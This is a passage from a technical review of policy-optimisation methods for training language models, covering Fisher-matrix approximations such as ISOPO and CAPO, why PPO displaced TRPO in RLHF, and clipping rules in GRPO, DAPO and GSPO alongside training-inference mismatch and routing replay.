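Huo, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Approximation of Inverse Fisher for Natural Policy Gradients*, estimate the Fisher matrix from a single gradient. If $u$ is the gradient of one action's log-probability, the damped estimate is $\lambda I+uu^\top$. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives its inverse directly:

$$(\lambda I+uu^\top)^{-1}g=\frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(g-\frac{u\,(u^\top g)}{\lambda+\|u\|^2}\Big).$$

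This takes a few vector operations and no extra passes through the network. But if $g$ comes from the same single action, it is $u$ times the advantage, and the formula reduces to $g/(\lambda+\|u\|^2)$, which shortens the step without changing its direction. TRPO uses curvature mainly to change the direction, so in this case the approximation loses most of the benefit of TRPO's solve. Huo and colleagues report faster learning than Adam and conjugate-gradient methods on standard control tasks, but they did not test language models.

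*ISOPO* (Abrahamsen, 2025) applies a similar idea to language models. The simpler of its two versions estimates how much KL divergence each answer's gradient would cause in each layer and scales the gradient down accordingly, so that an answer whose gradient would change the policy a lot can't dominate the update.

The second version of *ISOPO* also accounts for overlap between answers. Let each row of $J$ be the gradient of one answer's log-probability, and let $v$ hold the advantages. The update is

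$$J^\top(JJ^\top+cI)^{-1}v,$$

where $c$ is a damping constant. By a standard identity this equals $(J^\top J+cI)^{-1}J^\top v$, a damped natural gradient with the Fisher matrix estimated from the same answers. For 512 answers, the matrix to invert has only 512 rows instead of 7 billion. The difficulty moves to $J$, which would take 14 terabytes. Abrahamsen avoids storing it by working on one layer and a few answers at a time during the backward pass.

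The experiments used Qwen3-0.6B on grade-school math, with at most three runs per method in the main comparisons. By step 50, scaling by estimated divergence had reduced the policy's drift from its starting point, but scaling by ordinary gradient length had not. This suggests that even a crude Fisher estimate carries useful information, though the test was small.

### CAPO

CAPO uses curvature to decide which tokens to train on, but Adam still determines the direction of the update. To limit computation, CAPO models only the output layer, which turns the network's last internal vector $h$ into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In a Qwen2.5 model of the size Melo and colleagues trained, that layer holds about 7% of the parameters.

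For each sampled token, the method works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient that the token would give the output layer, and the change $U$ in the layer's weights that Adam would make in response.
2. Predict how far this change would move the policy. With $e$ for the vector that has a 1 at the sampled token and 0 elsewhere, and $\pi$ for the vector of probabilities, the estimate is
$$m_F=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\big((e-\pi)^\top Uh\big)^2\big].$$
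3. Predict how far it would change the objective, using the gradient and the second derivatives.
4. Leave the token out of the real update if either prediction exceeds its threshold.

The vector $Uh$ is the change in the scores, so the calculation never forms a Fisher matrix. CAPO also ignores tokens with negligible probability. The calculation took less than 3% of the running time, mostly to update Adam's averages. Melo and colleagues put the temporary memory at about 2 GB, but they assumed a last internal vector of 896 numbers. The vector has 3,584 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which would raise the memory to nearly 9 GB.

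The predictions match the real changes only moderately well. The rank correlation between $m_F$ and the estimated KL divergence of the update was about 0.6 in GRPO runs and between 0.46 and 0.50 in CAPO runs. Melo and colleagues argue that CAPO only needs to identify the largest shifts, not measure them accurately.

They also prove a guarantee of improvement, but it has the same weakness as the guarantees for TRPO. For answers of 1,024 tokens and advantages of at most 1, the theorem subtracts a penalty of about 860,000 times the square root of the divergence threshold. At their threshold of 0.0001, the penalty is roughly 8,600, far more than any possible reward.

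#### The thirtyfold gain

Melo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems and report that CAPO needed 30 times fewer answers than standard GRPO on the MATH dataset. Averaged over eight other benchmarks, it needed nine times fewer. The two methods ran with very different settings:

| | Standard GRPO | CAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Answers per batch | 1,152 | 96 |
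| Answers in 100 steps | 115,200 | 9,600 |
| Time per run on four H100s | about a day | about 4 hours |

The aggressive settings used a batch one-twelfth the size and a learning rate five times higher. The smaller batch alone would cut the number of answers needed by a factor of twelve if each step achieved as much. All the methods needed fewer answers under these settings, but CAPO also kept training stable. Over five random seeds, it kept its performance while GRPO, Dr. GRPO and REINFORCE all collapsed below the accuracy of the untrained model. The thirtyfold figure therefore reflects both the aggressive settings and CAPO. A fairer baseline would be GRPO under the same settings, stopped at its best checkpoint before the collapse.

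The stability result is still striking because CAPO rejected so few tokens, at most about 8% early in training and less than 2% later. Adding the same filter to Dr. GRPO and REINFORCE also prevented their collapse. However, the runs lasted only 100 steps, and Melo and colleagues leave longer training to future work. They also did not compare CAPO with a divergence mask such as DPPO's, so it isn't clear that curvature was needed to find the harmful tokens.

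### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, no published work appears to have run TRPO, or any natural gradient method that relies on conjugate gradient, on a language model with a billion or more parameters. Among related papers, *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) uses the natural policy gradient only as a theoretical model of training. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) solves a Fisher system without storing the matrix, but does so to adjust a model's internal activations while it runs rather than its parameters. *Escaping Local Optima in the Waddington Landscape* (2025) uses conjugate gradient to precondition PPO, but in a model of how cells respond to interventions.

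The full Fisher matrix of a large language model is impossible to store, but conjugate gradient avoids storing it. Running conjugate gradient on all the data takes a lot of compute, while running it on 10% of the data takes a reasonable amount by the standards of ordinary PPO. Nobody has tested whether a Fisher estimate from so few answers gives a good update direction, or whether a better direction would speed up learning.

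A useful comparison would separate the direction of the step from its length, since TRPO changes both. It could train one model of about 7 billion parameters in five ways, with the same prompts, rewards and number of answers per batch:

- GRPO with one Adam step per batch
- GRPO with clipping and four passes
- one step in Adam's direction, with TRPO's line search to set its length
- TRPO with Fisher-vector products on 10% of the data
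- TRPO with Fisher-vector products on all the data

If Adam with a line search matched TRPO, the benefit would come from limiting the divergence, and the conjugate-gradient solve would be unnecessary. If full-data TRPO won and subsampled TRPO did not, the 2015 subsampling shortcut would have failed at this scale. Each method would need its own tuning, including the damping for TRPO, and the results should show reward against both the number of answers generated and processor time. Under the pessimistic timing above, subsampled TRPO takes 2.2 times as long per iteration as a single Adam step, so to save time it would have to reach the same reward in fewer than half as many iterations.

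Running all five methods with five seeds each, at 100 steps per run, would take about 1,100 GPU-hours before tuning, based on the timings from CAPO. That is less than 0.3% of the GPU-hours in Khatri and colleagues' comparison of training recipes, none of which used curvature.

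## Why did PPO become the standard for RLHF?

RLHF began with TRPO. By 2019 the OpenAI researchers who helped develop RLHF had switched to PPO, and others later copied InstructGPT's PPO-based method. PPO may have become the standard because it needed less compute than the alternatives, because it trained better policies, or because the people building RLHF already had the code and knew how to run it. For language models, the published record fits the last explanation best. PPO's ease of use helps explain why the researchers had added it to their codebase.

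### From robots to InstructGPT

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained a reward model on people's choices between pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. It used TRPO to optimise policies against this model on eight simulated robot tasks. On seven Atari games, it used advantage actor-critic (A2C), a policy gradient method with a value network and no trust region. With 700 comparisons from people, the robot policies came close to those trained on the true reward.

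Christiano and colleagues said they used policy gradient methods because the reward model kept changing as new comparisons arrived, and such methods had coped with changing rewards before. That reason applies equally to TRPO and A2C, so it doesn't explain why they used TRPO for some tasks and A2C for others. They took their settings from earlier work on ordinary reinforcement learning and adjusted only TRPO's entropy bonus, which rewards varied actions. They changed it because TRPO relies on the trust region for exploration, and they thought this might not be enough when the reward was changing.

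When OpenAI announced PPO in 2017, it was already the company's default algorithm "because of its ease of use and good performance". The release contained parallel implementations of both PPO and TRPO. OpenAI also released PPO2, a GPU version of PPO that ran about three times as fast on Atari as its first PPO code. The announcement mentions no GPU version of TRPO.

Ziegler and colleagues used PPO2 for their language models. They chose the batch size, learning rate, number of passes and a few other settings, and left the rest at the defaults.

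| Work | Policies trained | Optimiser | Reason given with the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Simulated robots | TRPO | Copes with a changing reward |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Atari players | A2C | Copes with a changing reward |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | 774 million parameters | PPO | None |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020 | 1.3 and 6.7 billion | PPO | None, but the approach follows the 2019 work |
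| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | 1.3, 6 and 175 billion | PPO | Follows the 2020 work |
| Huang and colleagues, 2024 | 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion | PPO | Reproduces the 2020 work |

The papers also share authors. Paul Christiano co-wrote all four OpenAI papers in the table. Alec Radford co-wrote the PPO paper and then the language-model papers of 2019 and 2020. John Schulman, the first author of the TRPO and PPO papers, also co-wrote the InstructGPT paper.

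These teams changed parts of the method that caused trouble. The 2020 team gave the value model its own parameters and overhauled the labelling, and Ouyang and colleagues cut the passes over each batch from four to one. None of the teams reported replacing PPO, and they mainly compared their models with supervised models and human-written text, not with other optimisers. By 2020 the original argument about a changing reward had weakened, because the team collected labels in large batches and retrained the reward model between policy runs.

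#### An advantage that appeared later

Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF lowered their models' scores on several public language benchmarks. They reduced this decline by also training the models on next-word prediction with pretraining text. For each minibatch, they multiplied the pretraining gradient by 27.8 and added it to the PPO gradient. They used eight times as many pretraining examples as reinforcement learning episodes.

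Adding the pretraining gradient to PPO takes a few lines of code. OpenAI's 2017 announcement of PPO listed auxiliary losses among the things that TRPO doesn't easily accommodate. A TRPO user could add the pretraining gradient before the conjugate-gradient solve, but would then have to decide whether the divergence limit and the line search should cover the pretraining text too. PPO has this advantage over TRPO but not over REINFORCE, which also takes ordinary gradient steps. The issue came up three years after OpenAI switched to PPO, so it can help explain why OpenAI kept using PPO but not why it switched.

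#### Outside OpenAI

PPO was part of the work that Huang and colleagues set out to reproduce. They documented more than 20 implementation details, but they used a single learning rate for every training stage and all three model sizes, without a search. Their two larger models still outperformed the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. PPO evidently required careful implementation, though it was fairly insensitive to its settings.

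Some open projects had moved away from PPO by then. Huang and colleagues list Zephyr, Tulu (with up to 70 billion parameters) and Mixtral as models trained with DPO, which doesn't need new answers generated during training. Such methods were developed partly because PPO uses a lot of memory and has to generate text during training, and these demands counted against PPO as soon as a much less demanding method was available.

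### "Implementation Matters"

The case that PPO gives better results started with the robot experiments of 2017, where it beat TRPO on most tasks. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, asked how much of that lead came from PPO's objective. They found nine additions in OpenAI's standard PPO code that the paper on PPO had barely described or left out:

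1. a clip on the value model's predictions, which limits how far they move in one update
2. scaling of rewards by the running standard deviation of the discounted total
3. orthogonal initial weights, with a different scale for each layer
4. a learning rate that falls during training, on some tasks
5. a clip on rewards, usually at ±5 or ±10
6. normalisation of observations to mean 0 and variance 1
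7. a clip on observations, usually at ±10
8. hyperbolic tangent activations in both networks
9. a cap of 0.5 on the length of the whole gradient

None of these depends on PPO's objective, and TRPO could use nearly all of them with little change.

Engstrom and colleagues had enough computing power to test every combination of the first four. They trained simulated walkers and humanoids under all 16 combinations, tuning the learning rate for each and using five random seeds. Reward scaling, the falling learning rate and the initial weights each made a significant difference, and PPO needed all three to reach its highest reward.

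#### PPO and TRPO on equal terms

They then compared both algorithms with and without the additions, training at least 80 agents for each average:

| Method | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without additions | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO with additions, no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

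The standard PPO code beat plain TRPO by 501 points on the walker, 470 on the hopper and 220 on the humanoid. Giving the additions to TRPO closes 52% of that gap on the walker, 90% on the hopper and 202% on the humanoid. Removing them from PPO eliminates 111%, 79% and 60% of the gap, respectively. The additions' share of the lead varies a great deal, but it is above half on every task by either measure. This supports Engstrom and colleagues' conclusion that the additions account for most of PPO's gain over TRPO.

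Without the additions, PPO clearly beat TRPO only on the humanoid, and the 95% confidence intervals overlapped on the other two tasks. With them, PPO led on the walker, TRPO led on the humanoid, and the two were about level on the hopper. But Engstrom and colleagues searched for TRPO's best combination of additions and let its KL limit change during training, while PPO used the standard set. That search may partly explain TRPO's large lead on the humanoid.

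The version without clipping also had its additions chosen by search. On all three tasks, it beat the clipped version without additions. It matched the full PPO code on the humanoid, but scored slightly lower on the hopper and 425 points lower on the walker. Clipping was therefore not essential for good performance, but the gap on the walker is too large to dismiss.

#### What the updates did to the policy

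Engstrom and colleagues also measured how much successive humanoid policies differed. The largest probability ratio in the batch repeatedly exceeded the upper clip limit, both with and without the additions, even though PPO is supposed to keep ratios near 1. But the average KL divergence stayed small, in line with the limit of 0.07 they had set for TRPO. The results were similar on states held out from the update.

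Their explanation is that clipping can't limit the size of the first gradient step on a batch, which depends on the optimiser and the slope of the objective. The KL divergence between successive policies rose throughout training without the additions, but with them it peaked about halfway and then fell, as one might expect if a shrinking learning rate makes the later steps smaller.

#### What carries over to language models

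The PPO code outperformed the TRPO code on robot tasks, and a team choosing between them in 2017 didn't need to know why. Better results could well have helped make PPO the default at OpenAI, even if little of the improvement came from the clipped objective.

That lead gives much less reason to expect an advantage on language models. A pretrained transformer takes tokens as input, and its weights and activation functions are already set, so four of the nine additions (the initial weights, the activations and the two treatments of observations) have no obvious role. The other five can carry over. Ziegler and colleagues normalised their reward model's scores, and they presumably inherited the clip on the value model by keeping PPO2's defaults. When Ahmadian and colleagues compared PPO with REINFORCE-style methods for RLHF in 2024, PPO did worse, although one of its runs seems to have gone wrong.

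### GRPO: PPO without the value model

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, removes PPO's most expensive extra part and keeps the clipping. For each prompt, the old policy writes a group of $G$ answers. The advantage of answer $i$, in the form given in *Learning Domain Knowledge in Multimodal Large Language Models through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026), is

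$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Every token in the answer gets this same advantage. The objective, as written in *A Brief Overview* (2026), is then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)\Big],$$

where $|y_i|$ is the length of the answer in tokens. Many versions also subtract a KL penalty toward the reference model. They put it directly in the objective, whereas PPO for RLHF subtracts it from each token's reward.

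In a group of four answers where only the first is correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. The table shows the weight on each token's log-probability gradient at the first step, in thousandths. The last column shows the weights if the objective averaged over all 1,000 tokens together.

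| Answer | Reward | Tokens | Advantage | GRPO's weight per token | Weight with one average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | +1.73 | +4.33 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 0 | 100 | −0.58 | −1.44 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 0 | 300 | −0.58 | −0.48 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0 | 500 | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.58 |

GRPO first averages the loss over the tokens in each answer, so it discourages each token in a wrong 500-token answer only a fifth as strongly as each token in a wrong 100-token answer. As in RLOO, all tokens in an answer share one advantage, which doesn't show which tokens made the answer right or wrong.

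In return, GRPO saves a lot of memory by removing the value model. A value model with 7 billion parameters takes about 126 GB, counting its 32-bit weights, a 16-bit working copy, the gradient and Adam's running averages. TRPO's solver would add only 28 to 56 GB at that size. If memory had decided the choice between PPO and TRPO in 2019, the value model would have been an obvious thing to remove.

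Removing the value model doesn't seem to hurt on tasks with checkable answers. In Becker and colleagues' mathematics tests, GRPO, which has no value model, scored slightly higher than PPO when both used ordinary clipping. One pair of runs can't establish that GRPO is better, but it gives no sign that the value model justified the memory it used.

### DAPO: a wider upper bound

DAPO, from ByteDance, starts from GRPO and uses separate lower and upper clip limits:

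$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{\sum_i|y_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_t\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon_{\text{low}},1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\,A_i\big)\Big].$$

The usual limits are 0.2 below and 0.28 above, so a token with a positive advantage keeps its gradient until its probability has risen by 28% instead of 20%. The change matters most for rare tokens, since a token that starts at a probability of 0.9 can reach 1 in one round under either limit. If a token starts at 0.01 and gains the maximum allowed each round, it takes 22 rounds to reach 0.5 under the old limit and 16 under the new one.

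*APPO* (2026) lists three more changes in DAPO. DAPO averages the loss over tokens instead of answers, as in the last column of the table above. Its dynamic sampling replaces prompts whose answers all have the same reward, since such prompts contribute nothing to the update. It also adjusts the reward for overlong answers. The four changes are meant to prevent entropy collapse and instability when GRPO trains long chains of reasoning.

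To measure the effect of DAPO's wider clipping range, it has to be tested separately from DAPO's other changes. In the BandPO experiments, adding this range to GRPO raised average accuracy by 2.1 to 2.9 percentage points on three models and lowered it by 0.6 points on the fourth.

### GSPO: one ratio for the whole answer

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), from the team behind the Qwen models, keeps GRPO's advantages and changes what the clip range applies to. It computes a single ratio for each answer,

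$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|},$$

and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(s_iA_i,\;\text{clip}(s_i,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)\Big].$$

The root turns the product of the token ratios into their geometric mean. If every token's ratio is 1.01, $s_i$ is also 1.01, however long the answer is. Every token in an answer also gets the same weight in the gradient, $s_iA_i/|y_i|$, so a token with a large ratio doesn't get more weight than the others.

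This makes GSPO insensitive to a jump in a single token's ratio. If one token's ratio is 3 and the other 999 are 1, $s_i$ is only 1.0011, whereas PPO would drop that token's gradient if its advantage were positive. GSPO therefore needs a much narrower clip range. A range of 0.2 on $s_i$ would let the probability of a 1,000-token answer grow by a factor of about $10^{79}$ before clipping, while a range of 0.0003 would limit the factor to about 1.35. Once an answer crosses the limit in the direction its advantage favours, all of its tokens lose their gradient.

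GSPO reached a higher performance ceiling than DAPO's clipping in Khatri and colleagues' first round of tests, though several GSPO runs later diverged.

### What open-weight models use in 2026

Technical reports from 2026 describe several different ways of handling the ratio:

| Report | Objective |
|---|---|
| *GLM-5* (2026) | Clips each token's ratio on both sides |
| *The MiniMax-M2 Series* | CISPO, with a capped weight |
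| *Nemotron-Cascade 2* | GRPO with one step per batch, so clipping never acts |
| *RynnBrain* (2026) | GRPO with clipping and a reference penalty |

*GLM-5* trains agents for coding and search, where some episodes take far longer than others. It samples and trains asynchronously to keep processors busy, so one batch can contain answers from several old versions of the model. It records each token's probability at sampling time and clips the ratio of the current probability to the recorded one, which avoids storing the old versions to recompute their probabilities.

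*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses a related rule, which it credits to the GLM team. The rule masks the gradient of any token whose ratio is too far from 1, including tokens with negative advantages and high ratios, which PPO never clips. The experiments combined this mask with DAPO's clipping limits of 0.2 and 0.28. Training with both kept improving past 75 iterations and did better than training with plain importance weights. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the mask from that of the clipping.

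RynnBrain is a family of open models for robots and other physical tasks. Its developers chose GRPO because dropping the value model saves memory and simplifies training. Their published formula clips the ratio of whole-answer probabilities without taking the root that GSPO uses to adjust for answer length. Taken literally, with a limit of 0.2, the formula would start clipping a 1,000-token answer once the average token had become 0.018% more likely. It may therefore be shorthand for a version that uses token ratios.

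The four reports show that open-weight developers no longer share a standard update. In all four, the developers changed the InstructGPT update or used a different one. Four reports are too few to establish which objective is most common.

It is harder to tell which methods closed laboratories use. In 2022, OpenAI published InstructGPT's clip range, batch size, number of steps and penalty coefficient, which is enough to reconstruct the update. This doesn't establish what OpenAI uses now, let alone what Anthropic or Google use. Open models are trained with a variety of methods, which is a reason not to guess how closed ones are trained.

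### How well each explanation holds up

Lower computing requirements are a poor explanation for PPO's adoption. PPO with four passes over each batch probably takes at least as much arithmetic as TRPO with the subsampling its inventors recommended, and REINFORCE without a value model needs less memory than either. There is much better evidence that PPO saved researchers' time. OpenAI named ease of use as a reason for making PPO its default, already had a fast implementation, and could later add a pretraining objective with little work. These advantages favour PPO over TRPO, but they don't explain why OpenAI preferred PPO to a simpler policy gradient.

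The PPO code outperformed the TRPO code on robot tasks, mostly because of additions that have little to do with clipping. For language models, the OpenAI papers from 2019 to 2022 contain no comparison that could have justified choosing PPO, and the later evidence is unfavourable to it. PPO did produce good language models, which was probably reason enough to keep it, but this doesn't show that another method would have done worse.

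PPO seems to have become the standard for RLHF because researchers inherited it from earlier projects. The evidence includes shared authors, the reuse of PPO2 with its default settings, and citations from each paper to the one before. The switch from TRPO to PPO also followed a change in OpenAI's default algorithm. The later history fits this explanation too. GRPO dropped the value model when memory became a burden but kept the clipped ratio, and NVIDIA's teams still start from GRPO's objective even in runs where the clip can never take effect.

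This evidence is circumstantial, though, because the papers would look much the same if OpenAI had tried TRPO and REINFORCE on GPT-2 in 2018, found them worse, and never published the results. Internal records from those years would settle the question.

An inexpensive experiment could test the other two explanations, because Ziegler and colleagues released their code, some of their labels and a model with 124 million parameters. A team could train that model with PPO, TRPO and REINFORCE, each with and without the same reward scaling, gradient cap and learning-rate schedule, and compare the policies at equal distance from the reference model. It should also record processor time and the number of tuning runs each method needed. If PPO reached a clearly higher reward, better results would become a serious explanation after all. If TRPO reached a similar reward but only after many failed runs,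 saving researchers' time would look like the deciding reason. If all the methods reached similar rewards with similar effort, inheritance would remain the main reason for choosing PPO.

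## Does training need a limit on each update, and does clipping provide one?

PPO's history doesn't settle whether language models need a limit on each update. Ahmadian and colleagues switched clipping off in RLHF and saw no meaningful difference in reward. Qi and colleagues trained a reasoning model with no limit on its updates, and it collapsed even at a very low learning rate. Both results can be true because clipping acts on the difference between the model being updated and the one that generated the samples, and that difference varies a great deal between systems.

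### Where the difference comes from

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, split the probability ratio into two factors:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu}=\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu}\times\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the probability the sampling software recorded when it chose the token, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the probability the training software computes for that token with the same parameters. The factor $\pi_{\text{old}}/\mu$ measures the training-inference mismatch, and $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$ measures staleness, which is the change in the model since it generated the answer.

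Staleness comes mostly from trying to speed up training. A model writes its tokens one after another, so extra processors can produce more answers at once but can't finish a long answer sooner. Teams therefore collect large batches and split them into several updates.

Asynchronous systems add to this because they train on finished answers while others are still in progress. *DORA* (2026) describes the usual safeguard, a fixed cap on how many versions old a sample may be. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the delay while the model generates an answer from the delay while the finished answer waits for training. A long answer can even span several versions of the model, so its beginning and end come from different policies.

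Mismatch arises because the two programs use different numerical routines and often different precision. Sampling software can also give different results for the same input, because the fastest routines may round differently from one batch to the next. In a mixture-of-experts model, the two programs can select different subnetworks (the experts). Updates also change which experts are selected, so routing contributes to both factors.

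### A ratio of 900

Suppose the sampling software gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the training software, with the same parameters, gives it 0.9. The ratio is 900 before any update. (Li and colleagues, who use these numbers, print them the other way round, which would make the ratio about 0.001.)

If the advantage is −1, PPO compares an unclipped term of −900 with a clipped term of −1.2 and uses the lower one, −900. The token therefore keeps its gradient, with 900 times the weight of a token whose two probabilities agree. PPO's rule assumes that earlier updates mistakenly made a bad token more likely, in which case a strong correction is right, but here no update has changed the token's probability.

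The weight is correct on average, but in the rare batch that contains such a token, it makes the update extremely large. Capping the length of the whole gradient helps little, because it also shrinks every other token's contribution. Capping each token's weight is more direct. Zheng and colleagues use a cap of 5, which would reduce the weight of 900 to 5.

### The collapse experiments

Qi and colleagues tested stability by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve at least some of the time. With enough training, a stable method should easily bring accuracy on those problems close to 100%. Each batch contained eight answers to each of 64 problems and was used for four gradient steps. The team trained in BF16 to expose numerical problems.

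| Method | Limit on the change in a token's probability | Limit measured from | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain importance weighting | None | | Collapsed |
| CISPO, weights capped at 3 | None | | Collapsed earlier |
| MiniRL | Ratio between 0.8 and 1.28 | Recomputed probabilities | Collapsed |
| MiniRL, weights capped at 3 | Ratio between 0.8 and 1.28 | Recomputed probabilities | Collapsed earlier |
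| GRPO | Ratio between 0.8 and 1.28 | Recorded probabilities | No collapse reported |
| DPPO | Total variation 0.15 or KL 0.05 | Recorded probabilities | Stable, near-perfect reward |

MiniRL is Zheng and colleagues' simplified form of PPO. In the runs without an effective limit, the gap between the two programs' probabilities grew during training until performance collapsed. Training therefore causes part of the mismatch, and a gap that starts small may not stay small.

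To find the harmful updates, Qi and colleagues went back to plain importance weighting and added a minimal mask, which dropped a token's gradient only if the advantage was negative and the token's probability had fallen by at least 0.5 since sampling. This stabilised training. A threshold of 0.8 was too loose to do so, and a threshold of 0.5 measured from recomputed probabilities also failed.

At most 0.5% of updates crossed the 0.5 threshold. Their share rose and fell with the instability of the reward, and removing them prevented the collapse, which is stronger evidence that they contributed to it. Qi and colleagues suspect that penalizing a high-probability token damages the model's existing knowledge. This is plausible because the lost probability has to go to other tokens, and a negative advantage does not show which of them are good.

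Clipping failed in this experiment because it was applied against the wrong probabilities. Ordinary clipping against the recorded probabilities would have caught these updates, because a token whose probability has fallen by 0.5 has a ratio of at most 0.5 to its recorded value. The experiment is therefore good evidence for having some limit, but much weaker evidence for replacing PPO's ratio with a divergence.

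The test shows that a low learning rate doesn't guarantee stability. It doesn't establish how often collapse happens in ordinary training, because it covers only one small dense model trained repeatedly on the same problems, with each problem recurring about every 23 batches.

### Recorded or recomputed probabilities?

PPO clips the ratio of a token's current probability to its old probability. When the sampling and training software give different probabilities for the same token, the old probability can be either the one recorded at sampling or the one the training software recomputes afterwards. Many open-source systems use the recomputed probability.

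The practice goes back to a paper by Jacob Hilton, Karl Cobbe and John Schulman, *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (2021). They pointed out that the old policy does two jobs in PPO. It corrects for the fact that another policy chose the samples, and it marks the point from which an update may not stray too far. Only the correction needs the policy that actually generated the data. Their decoupled objective uses a more recent policy, $\pi_{\text{prox}}$, for the limit:

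$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_t w_t\,\min\big(r_tA_t,\;\text{clip}(r_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big],\qquad w_t=\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)},\quad r_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{prox}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

The weight $w_t$ stays constant during the update. If the two old policies are the same, $w_t=1$ and the formula is ordinary PPO. *Sherpa* (2026), which trains a teaching model asynchronously, uses the policy just before the current update as $\pi_{\text{prox}}$.

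Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman tested the idea on 16 video games with artificially aged samples. Ordinary PPO performed worse with even slightly stale samples, while the decoupled version lost little until the samples were about eight iterations old. Limiting change from the policy that generated the samples slowed learning unnecessarily when the samples were slightly stale, but the extra stability helped when they were very stale.

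*RLVR without Ineffective Samples* (2026) adds an argument that applies to systems that reuse samples from several past policies. If each sample limits the update relative to the policy that generated it, different samples keep the model close to different old versions. Measuring the limit from one recent policy instead gives every sample the same reference point.

Qi and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. DPPO's KL version was stable, but when they changed only its limit, measuring it from recomputed probabilities instead of the recorded ones, the mismatch grew and performance collapsed. The theory supports this, because the error bound depends on the distance from the policy that generated the samples, whatever caused that distance. Using the recorded probabilities also avoids an extra forward pass, which saves roughly a quarter of the training computation.

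Two invented tokens show what each choice gets wrong:

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded at sampling | 0.010 | 0.90 |
| Recomputed, same parameters | 0.014 | 0.35 |
| Current probability | 0.014 | 0.30 |
| Advantage | +1 | −1 |
| Clipping against the recorded value | Ratio 1.40, no gradient | Ratio 0.33, no gradient |
| Clipping against the recomputed value | Ratio 1.00, keeps gradient | Ratio 0.86, keeps gradient |
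| DPPO, total variation 0.15, recorded value | Moved 0.004, keeps gradient | Moved 0.60, no gradient |

Clipping against the recorded value discards token A even though the model hasn't changed, because a small numerical error on a rare token produces a large ratio. Clipping against the recomputed value lets training keep lowering token B's probability, even though it is already 0.60 below what the sampler used. DPPO's rule keeps token A and stops lowering token B's probability. Much of the objection to recorded probabilities is therefore an objection to using ratios for rare tokens, and it doesn't apply when the limit is on the change in probability.

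*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) introduces VeXact, a system whose sampling and training probabilities agree exactly. Comparisons with VeXact showed that a mismatch between these probabilities could by itself destabilise training in a wide range of setups. Neither recomputing the probabilities nor skipping recomputation fully removed the effect, but carefully chosen combinations of existing corrections came close to matching VeXact.

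### MiniRL and routing replay

The largest experiments favoring recomputation come from Zheng and colleagues, who work on the Qwen models. Their method, MiniRL, weights each token's gradient by the full ratio of the token's current probability to its recorded probability, which corrects for both mismatch and staleness. It uses the recomputed probability only to determine whether to clip. The team trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 4,096 mathematics problems. They deliberately made the mismatch large by sampling in 8-bit precision and training in 16-bit. Each gradient step used 1,024 answers, and the study took hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours.

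With one update per batch, MiniRL is just the policy gradient with a correction for mismatch, and it was the most stable method tested. Removing the correction made training collapse quickly. NVIDIA's single-update method has no such correction but worked in several large models, so whether training collapses without one presumably depends on how large the mismatch is.

With two or four updates per batch, training needed both clipping and routing replay, which fixes the choice of experts during the updates. Leaving out either one led to early collapse. Routing replay comes in two versions:

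- R2 reuses the experts that the training software chose for the old policy. This reduces staleness but leaves the mismatch before the first update as it was.
- R3 reuses the experts that the sampling software chose, which reduces both.

The drawback of both is that the model with fixed routing isn't quite the model that will generate the next batch. R3 changes the routing from the first update and R2 only from the second. That may be why R2 did better with two updates per batch, while R3 did better with four and eight, where R2 couldn't keep training stable. With a single update per batch, R3 reduced the mismatch but brought no gain.

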